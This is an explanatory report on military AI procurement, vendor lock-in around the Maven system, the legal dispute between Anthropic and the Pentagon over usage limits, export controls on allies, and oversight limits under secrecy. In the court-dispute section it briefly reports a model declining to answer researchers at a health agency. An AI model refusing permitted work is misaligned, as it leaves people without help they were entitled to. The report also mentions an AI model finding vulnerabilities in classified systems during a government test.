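Competition has become quicker too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that other transaction agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to select a supplier from months to "single-digit days". ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that in one marketplace, Tradewinds, companies submit short videos instead of answering long formal requests. This makes it cheaper for a small company to compete. But a video of an image-recognition model finding tanks on a clear day doesn't show how well it works in snow. The largest sums may also come after the competition, when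 the government raises the ceiling on an existing contract, usually without giving rivals a new chance to bid.

Testing is harder to judge because the older method also has a weakness. A thorough test of January's software may not apply to the version soldiers use in June. Repeated trials, like those the Army runs, are suited to software that keeps changing, provided somebody outside the programme measures the errors and can delay the next release. The Pentagon has few people for some of this work. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

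Before software can run on a military network, an official must accept the risk of connecting it, and this security approval can still take up to 18 months. Stanley said the Pentagon was reviewing the process to speed it up. A faster process would help new suppliers, but reviewers could miss a flaw that lets an enemy read or alter the targets on the map.

### How buyers become dependent on one supplier

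A buyer is locked in when it can't change supplier without substantial cost, rework or inconvenience. Officials from several organisations told GAO they feared lock-in because the Pentagon's AI office was relying on one contractor's software in its experiments.

Data can be difficult to move between systems even when the government owns it. Suppose Maven records the launcher under the camouflage net with links to a radar return, three images, an analyst's doubts and the battery assigned to strike it. A rival system could easily import the coordinates, but if it couldn't read the links, its map would show a launcher without the reasons for believing it was one. GAO found that proprietary interfaces, the connections through which one program requests data from another, limited the Pentagon's ability to connect and update applications. A Marine Corps message quoted by Vincent describes the data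 and interfaces in Maven as belonging to the department. This strengthens the government's position, but a competitor still needs the data in a form it can use.

Having trained users is another reason to keep an existing system. If each of Maven's 100,000 users needed only eight hours to learn a replacement, the retraining would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. That estimate excludes the time needed to replace tools that staff have built for themselves. The Joint Warfare Centre ran a separate course for NATO's own developers, and anything they build in Maven may not work elsewhere.

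A rival with better software must also wait for security approval, and might need more than a year to get onto the same classified networks. The Pentagon has already had this problem with language models. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes so much work. He promised that this would never happen again.

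Program-of-record status could add to all of this, since the services would write training and maintenance plans around the product. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the platform all the others depend on, "that would lock them in for a decade."

The usual reply is that open interfaces and several suppliers can prevent this. In May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office launched Open DAGIR, a plan to combine shared infrastructure with applications licensed from different companies. Maven accepts tools from other suppliers, according to Breaking Defense, and officials told GAO that their work on better interfaces had succeeded. If a company's image-recognition tool performs badly, the Pentagon can in principle replace it and keep the map.

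That mostly protects the buyer from the makers of individual tools. Replacing the underlying platform is harder, and every tool that depends on it can make it harder still. The Army's plan goes further by paying two companies to build competing versions. Yet The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that Palantir's software is also part of the data layer of the Army's system. Having several lead contractors therefore doesn't guarantee independence from any one company.

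Some lock-in may also be worth accepting, because a common platform could fix the auditors' main complaint in 2025, that commands kept building separate systems that didn't work together. Several platforms with good interfaces might offer both choice and a shared picture of operations, but the Pentagon has struggled with this approach. Another audit, from January 2025, found that several weapons programmes had not taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the department gave them too little incentive. The Pentagon or NATO could test its dependence on Maven by moving one headquarters to a rival system for an exercise and recording what stopped working, how long the staff needed to recover and what it cost. There seems to be no public account of either trying this.

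## Who can restrict, change or switch off the software after purchase

Suppliers of command software, and their governments, often keep more influence over it after the sale than the maker of a rocket launcher keeps over the launcher. The launcher's maker can refuse to sell spare parts, but it can't change how the launcher works once an artillery unit has it. The suppliers' greater influence is a further concern for an armed force that can't easily replace its software.

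### What outsiders keep after a sale

A licence sets out what the buyer may do with the software and for how long. If the buyer breaks the terms, the supplier can sue or decline to renew, but the software may keep working.

Updates give a supplier more practical power. Palantir can change Maven piece by piece while people are using it, as it did after Minab. To change a large language model, though, a developer usually has to train a new version and deliver it in place of the old one, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. A supplier can also cause trouble by withholding updates. The old software keeps running, but its image-recognition models don't improve in snow, and nobody repairs newly found security flaws.

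Whoever runs the servers can cut off access. A ministry can avoid this by keeping the software on its own machines, but then it needs people who can maintain it, and they often work for the supplier. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers at Scarlet Dragon. If such engineers leave, the first serious fault may put the shared map out of use.

A buyer who has the source code, the instructions that programmers write, can check what a conventional program does and repair it without the supplier. Source code is much less useful for a language model, because it reveals little about the behaviour that training produced. The supplier's government can use export law to forbid a delivery, an update or a use abroad, even when the company is willing to help.

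Palantir says NATO's battlefield AI has no kill switch, according to The Vanguard USA. Even if that is true, NATO would still need new versions, repairs and possibly American export approval.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the most detailed public account of the dispute that followed.

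Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

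On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would name Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it shut a company out of sensitive procurement. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court found these threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

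The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those already using it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and the phase-out period let the military keep using Claude during the war while officials prepared to remove it.

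Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two limits.

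Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

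### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

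On 27 August, the California district court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had backed away from its assertion that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Its limits on use were purely contractual. The Pentagon and cloud companies also test each new version before operational use.

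On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that never change.

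The majority also relied on past refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency. The California record suggests this is weak evidence about military use. It describes a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

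The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute, and neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to switch off a copy the Pentagon already has. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned that claim and that the appeals court relied instead on training and possible updates. The appeal therefore depended largely on whether control over the next version is enough to justify the designation.

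The majority's concern has some merit, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations and a headquarters can't use the same model forever. But it applies equally to every company that trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

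The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), so Anthropic's earlier success in California did not get it back into Pentagon work. The September ruling also lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude on department work, but doesn't bar it from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

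On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

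### How long it took to replace Claude

Two people familiar with Maven said that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to remove Claude (Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

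In early March the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline of about the start of September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off them. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

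Sankar has an interest in saying that the change of model did not harm Palantir's product, and there seems to be no public comparison of how well the old and new models work in Maven. If he is right, the Pentagon still needed roughly seven months to make the switch, and it had a cooperative supplier, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. If a company cut off access overnight, a headquarters could lose its summaries and planning tools long before anyone rebuilt them.

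### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. He told agencies how to limit suppliers' control, and also ordered a classified annex and a revision of the autonomous weapons directive.

Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, or to disable, degrade or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear from the grammar whether this last condition applies only to modifications. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary for the public, applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

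A contract can forbid a company to change or switch off the software, but it can't remove the company's ability to do so. Agencies may also need technical measures, such as keeping the software on government servers and inspecting each update before installing it. Trump's memorandum doesn't define which modifications are "material". Reviewing every small change could delay fixes that soldiers need, but if officials review only the large changes, they could miss a small one that alters which targets appear first.

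Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policies. The order includes subcontractors, so it could apply to the supplier of a language model inside Palantir's software. Agencies can terminate for default, when the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They may grant waivers of up to a year where national security makes the relationship necessary, and the agency head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

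Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) treats this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may apply it that way, but the text is less definite. It doesn't include the phrase "any lawful use", and a limit that exists only in a contract doesn't disable anything by technical means. But officials could argue that a company that forbids a use is trying to "prevent" it.

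CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes ending the contract as the backstop to a ban on "kill switches". That is a poor backstop if the agency has no replacement, because soldiers would also lose the software. Trump's order that agencies update their buying procedures within 120 days, by 3 October, is a more useful protection because it is meant to let them quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. But this works only if someone has tested the second model with Maven before the first becomes unavailable.

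### Who should set the limits

The main argument for leaving the limits to government is accountability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. If a company's rule stopped a lawful strike on the launcher from the earlier example, and the launcher then sank a ship, the commander would have to answer for it, while the company's executives probably would not.

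A headquarters using models from five suppliers might have to follow five sets of restrictions during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons to prevent a supplier from interrupting an operation, but weaker reasons to object to a restriction that the buyer knows about before signing. The Pentagon could have bought another model, and eventually did. Michael's account of the December meeting is the government's best evidence that Anthropic wanted more than an agreed restriction, since a real-time call would have given the company a say in a particular operation. But the call would have been to request an exception to a prohibition, and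 without that option the contract would have barred the use.

Supporters of Anthropic see its refusal as a useful check. Developers may know about failures in their models that a buyer does not, and Amodei told the Pentagon that his limits came from this knowledge. "Any lawful use" also gives the executive wide discretion, because its own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret. Courts and Congress can correct them only if they find out. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians have urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*,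 2026).

This check is weak, however. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within months the Pentagon was testing their models. Anthropic also couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not directly detect a breach of its terms. And the public has to hope that the company's motives are good, since another chief executive might refuse to help defend a country because the attacker is a valuable customer.

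On balance, it seems reasonable to let a supplier refuse a sale or state its limits in advance, but to give it no means of stopping the software during an operation. That leaves open whether the two uses should be allowed, which Congress is better placed to decide than Hegseth or Amodei. If Congress banned them, a contract permitting "any lawful use" would exclude them too.

### How Washington limited a European missile

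An ally that buys American software has to deal with the US government as well as the supplier. The main American rules for military exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), can give the US government a say over what happens to controlled technology after the first sale, including when a foreign company has built it into its own product.

Storm Shadow, which France calls SCALP, is a European cruise missile that Britain and France supplied to Ukraine. Before each launch, planners have to prepare a route and load its data. ECFR reports that the mission-planning software and data fell under ITAR, the US arms export rules, so using them required Washington's approval. As a result, Ukraine initially could not fire the missiles at targets inside internationally recognised Russian territory.

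Delaying the strikes didn't require anyone to switch off a missile. But ECFR's account doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the law and how much to politics. Washington could have approved the strikes from the start, and London or Paris may have had their own reasons for caution.

The same rules could have wider effects on a command system. Suppose a European headquarters uses American software to find the launcher on the hostile coast, choose a battery and send the order, and Washington opposes the strike. If American approval covered only one missile's planning data, the headquarters could choose another weapon. If it covered the command software, the headquarters might also lose the map, the list of options and the link to the battery. No public case shows this happening, but European governments have reason to consider it because the United States temporarily suspended intelligence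 and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025.

### The Ankara pledge and the drone software

NATO governments pledged interoperability at their Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026. To keep that pledge, they need common standards for their drones, AI models and "warfighting cloud", a shared computing system for military data. Whoever maintains the standards can influence what everyone else can connect or change.

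The American Government Reference Architecture is a common software foundation for operating drones from different manufacturers, and it lets users add new algorithms, weapons and sensors. It is nominally open source, meaning that outsiders can read and adapt the code, but ECFR says that the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution, and that parts of it fall under ITAR, the US arms export rules.

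Developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that the Americans had not disclosed the source code for substantial parts of the software. This is a small sample, and the companies may have commercial reasons to dislike an American standard. European governments may also have seen more of the code than the companies. If they haven't, they can't fully check what the software would do on their drones or adapt the hidden parts themselves, for example to make a drone search for a new kind of decoy.

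### Access to the newest models

The US government also influences which allies can use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The current argument over access is mostly about cyber security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. American agencies have tested the model for cyber defence and digital espionage.

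European governments also wanted access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it. Stanciuc describes Washington as alternating between export controls and wider allied access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for using Mythos in defensive security work. An ally can't plan around a model it might lose access to next year. In a command system, American staff could move to a better planning model while an allied headquarters stays on the old one or loses the function altogether.

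NSPM-11 doesn't solve this problem for allies. Its ban on disabling software protects systems that American personnel depend on, and the approval it requires is the US government's. The Pentagon has told its suppliers to give up a kind of control that the US government can still exercise over allies through export law.

### Three ways for Europe to reduce its dependence

The quickest option for European governments is to adopt American standards and software and negotiate better terms. NATO has already bought its own version of Maven, and no ally except Ukraine has integrated its forces digitally on the American scale, so this would probably cost the least at first. It would also make it easier for European forces to fight alongside American units. Governments could ask for the right to inspect the code, run the software on their own servers and keep using it if relations deteriorate. They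 could also seek export approval in advance for agreed uses. But Washington might refuse, or withdraw its approval in a crisis, when the allies would have little time to find an alternative.

ECFR prefers a common code base that every participating government can read. An independent multinational authority would certify, manage and distribute it. The Linux Foundation has a similar role, looking after the core of the Linux operating system while many companies adapt it. If one country left, the others would still have the code and could keep working on it.

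Members would have to pay for engineers, security testing and a permanent organisation, and agree on changes to the software. A dispute between governments could delay an urgent repair. American contributions might still fall under ITAR unless Washington exempted them. Even with open code, members couldn't see how a closed language model behaves, and they would still need computers to run one. Linux is a helpful comparison for shared maintenance, but its developers don't have to coordinate the release of secret military functions.

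If the United States rejects joint control, ECFR wants the EU to build a separate system with Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. This would offer the most protection from American export decisions, provided the builders also avoided American components. ECFR concedes that the cost would be high, but argues that giving up control could cost more. It gives no figures for either, so the comparison is a judgement about risk. Ukraine's Delta shows that a country much poorer than the United States can build a useful command system, but not that a dozen or more governments could agree on one.

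A separate system would also need AI models. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States, and calls for an entire European AI ecosystem. It also describes military adoption of AI across Europe as uneven. Until European developers can match the American models, independence might mean accepting worse ones. Smaller countries could also end up depending on France or Germany instead of the United States, unless the new system were jointly governed.

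Europe could use American standards to exchange data with US forces while keeping a simpler system of its own for the map, the orders and the links to weapons. That system might have a slower planning tool and no frontier model. A useful target would be to run a headquarters for several weeks without American updates, staff or approvals, and to practise doing so before a crisis.

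## How secrecy rules limit oversight

Since Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, outside oversight of an AI command system depends on Congress, auditors, courts and journalists. The executive branch decides much of what each of them may see.

### How information becomes secret

Original classification is one of two ways American officials classify information. An official with special authority decides for the first time that a piece of information needs protection. Under the 2009 executive order that defines the three levels of secrecy, the official must be able to describe the damage disclosure could do and must set a date or event after which the secrecy ends. Suppose an image-recognition model misses some launchers under camouflage nets, and an Air Force official decides that the share it misses is Secret. She records this decision in a classification guide, which lists the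 secret facts about a programme and the level of each.

Derivative classification carries her decision into new documents. An analyst who mentions the miss rate in a briefing, or a sergeant who paraphrases it in an email, has to use the same marking without reassessing the damage. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, according to a Pentagon notice described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), but almost anyone who writes from classified sources makes derivative ones. One overcautious entry in a guide can therefore make thousands of documents secret.

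Facts that are harmless separately can also become secret when combined. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives the example of a satellite photograph of a field, which may need no protection alone but can become highly classified once someone adds the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit. Maven is designed to combine data, so what appears on its map may need a higher classification than any of the data that went into it.

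The Pentagon can place its most sensitive work in a special access programme, which restricts information to approved people even among those with the right clearance. By law it must report these programmes to the congressional defence committees every year, but the defence secretary can waive this for a particular programme and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Pentagon openly acknowledges Maven, but an acknowledged system could take in data from a programme whose existence is secret, and an auditor cleared for the system might not be cleared for that programme.

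Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose suppliers' trade secrets without authorisation, even though the secrets are not classified. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and other confidential business information. Sometimes officials can't show auditors the information because the supplier never gave it to the government. The Air Force told government auditors that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

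### What outsiders don't know about Claude in Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran, and Palantir's software relied on Claude at the time. Officials have not disclosed what Claude did in the strikes. It may have summarised reports, proposed courses of action or helped to prioritise targets. A mistake in prioritising targets could affect which building a missile hits first, which is more serious than the hour that a faulty morning summary might waste.

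Outsiders also can't tell how often officers rejected Claude's answers, which instructions Palantir had given the model, or whether anyone kept a record of the prompts. No public evidence connects Claude to the strike on the school at Minab, where reporters traced the error to an old label in a target database. But outsiders can't rule out a connection without the file on that target and the history of changes to it. Each overseer's power depends on whether it could get that file, tell the public what it found, and make the Pentagon change anything.

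### Congress

Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, though their staff do. The armed services and intelligence committees could ask for the Minab file in a closed hearing and, if the Pentagon refused, vote to subpoena it. They would find it harder to publish what they learned. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A member who did the same today would risk punishment by the chamber and might lose access to classified information.

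Congress has more power over future systems than over strikes that have already happened, because it controls funding and can write new duties into the annual defence act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards, and one creates a steering committee of senior officials to set AI policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act also requires an annual report on the Pentagon's plan to unify its datalinks, the connections that carry data between aircraft, ships and headquarters.

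Requiring another report doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. The number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could cut the time needed to draft a report from 200 hours to five. That would free staff for other work. But the draft can only reflect the papers an official loads into the software, and Congress may not know which ones the official left out.

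Military Times reports that three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September 2026 that they feared agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They were in the minority, so they couldn't issue a subpoena without Republican votes.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress and has a legal right to most agency records. It employs people with security clearances and can sue an agency that refuses to cooperate, although the President can block some of its demands, especially on intelligence. If a committee asked it to examine how staff checked targets in Iran, GAO could probably see far more than a journalist.

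The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually can't publish its reviews of military AI in full. The Pentagon checks drafts for sensitive information, and the public version of GAO's 2022 review of the department's AI strategies left out what the Pentagon considered sensitive. Readers of a public version can't tell whether the omitted material would have helped an enemy or only embarrassed an official.

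GAO can't order the Pentagon to follow its recommendations, but it can keep them open for years and ask Congress to turn them into law. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its own AI workforce, and made three recommendations. By September 2025, the Pentagon had sent no further information about them. After another GAO review, of how the Pentagon tests weapons, the department accepted seven of 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

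The public knows less about military AI than about AI in civilian agencies. Civilian agencies submit lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. Based on these lists, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in one year.

### GAO's review of ten projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a rare look at AI projects inside the Pentagon. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which is also meant to speed up adoption. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020, set out six tenets in a 2021 memo and drew up a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. Its Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance, and the services and defence agencies do much of the work. The office lost some standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research and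 engineering chief. Its head had previously reported to the Deputy Secretary.

GAO surveyed ten organisations between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included AI agents and software for recognising targets. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

Officials on six of the projects said they had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor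 their systems' outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

The six officials who had found risks may have been doing their jobs well. The four who reported none could be more worrying, because it is hard to think of a military AI system with no operational risk, though GAO didn't establish how hard they had looked. The four projects with unaligned requirements didn't necessarily break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", and that some projects were at an early stage.

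The uncertainty about monitoring is the hardest answer to excuse, because image-recognition models can get worse when the weather changes, as soldiers found with Maven. If nobody checks the outputs, a model that passed its tests in summer could mislabel vehicles all winter.

Ten projects can't show how common any of this is. GAO didn't choose them at random, and the auditors warned against generalising. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves, before the war with Iran and before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI-first" force. Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, was not among the ten.

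The survey can still show that a problem exists, because three officials who run projects couldn't say whether monitoring would continue. The Pentagon could find out more by asking everyone running the other 368 projects the same question.

Secrecy may also weaken the Pentagon's own checks. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team building a secret targeting model might therefore have less help checking it than a team building unclassified software to order spare parts.

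GAO also found that the council through which the organisations share such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four of them ran into difficulties that collaboration might have eased. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to mean much. Officials had also told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being restructured, which is a better reason for doubt.

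### The inspector general and the weapons tester

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well. The office can demand internal records and subpoena documents from suppliers, so it could seek the Minab file from both Central Command and Palantir. Two things limit its independence. The Secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must receive notice. The President can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

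The *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI. It was published with some passages redacted, but its main finding was public. The AI office was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The DoD OIG said the missing policy had caused confusion between that office and the department's chief information officer. The inspector general can recommend a remedy and follow up on it, but the Secretary decides whether to adopt it.

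The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons and other major systems work under realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to evaluate their own purchases. The director can obtain test data from across the department and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. For 2021, the office produced a restricted edition of its annual report with details that the public edition left out.

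The testing director's main leverage is a law that bars a major weapons programme from full production until the director has reported on its tests. This works for a missile, because the factory has to wait, but less well for software that thousands of people already use under licence and that the supplier changes every few weeks. Hegseth also cut the director's office to roughly half its size in May 2025. The director may therefore be the best-qualified official to measure Maven's false alerts, but the office could struggle to repeat the test for each important update.

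### Courts and journalists

A court can order the government to produce evidence, and a judge can read classified documents in private, but only after someone with a legal right to sue brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had harmed its business. The lawsuit made the company's terms public, but it didn't reveal what officers had asked Claude to do in Iran, because the judges didn't need to know that to decide the case.

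The families of the children killed at Minab would have a much harder time suing. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, reasoning that courts could not second-guess the President's decision to strike. Even if a case goes ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, and sometimes the case cannot continue without that evidence. A court that rules against the government can compel it to act, which neither GAO nor the inspector general can do.

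Journalists cannot force anyone to give them information and have no right to classified files. They depend on documents officials release, people willing to talk and evidence such as satellite images. But they are freer than any official overseer to publish what they find, because the Supreme Court's ruling in the Pentagon Papers case set a very high bar for blocking publication. Their sources have less protection and can go to prison for leaking classified information. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting.

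Most of what the public knows about the error at Minab comes from reporters, but without the target file, readers can't tell which of the reporters' sources were better informed.

### Oversight in Britain

British ministers sit in Parliament and answer to it, but this doesn't give ordinary members more access to secrets. The House of Commons Defence Committee can call witnesses and request papers, but it can't force a minister to hand over a classified file. The whole House can try to, but the government usually has the votes to defeat the attempt. Civil servants who appear before the committee speak on behalf of their ministers.

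Unlike the Defence Committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee has powers set in law, and its members see secret material from the intelligence agencies, although the Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports before publication. It covers defence intelligence but has little authority over current military operations. Neither committee could be in a position to oversee an AI command system fully, because the Defence Committee can examine the programme but not its secret material, and the Intelligence and Security Committee mostly can't see a targeting cell's secrets. Like GAO, Britain's National Audit Office has strong rights to documents but can't order a ministry to change.

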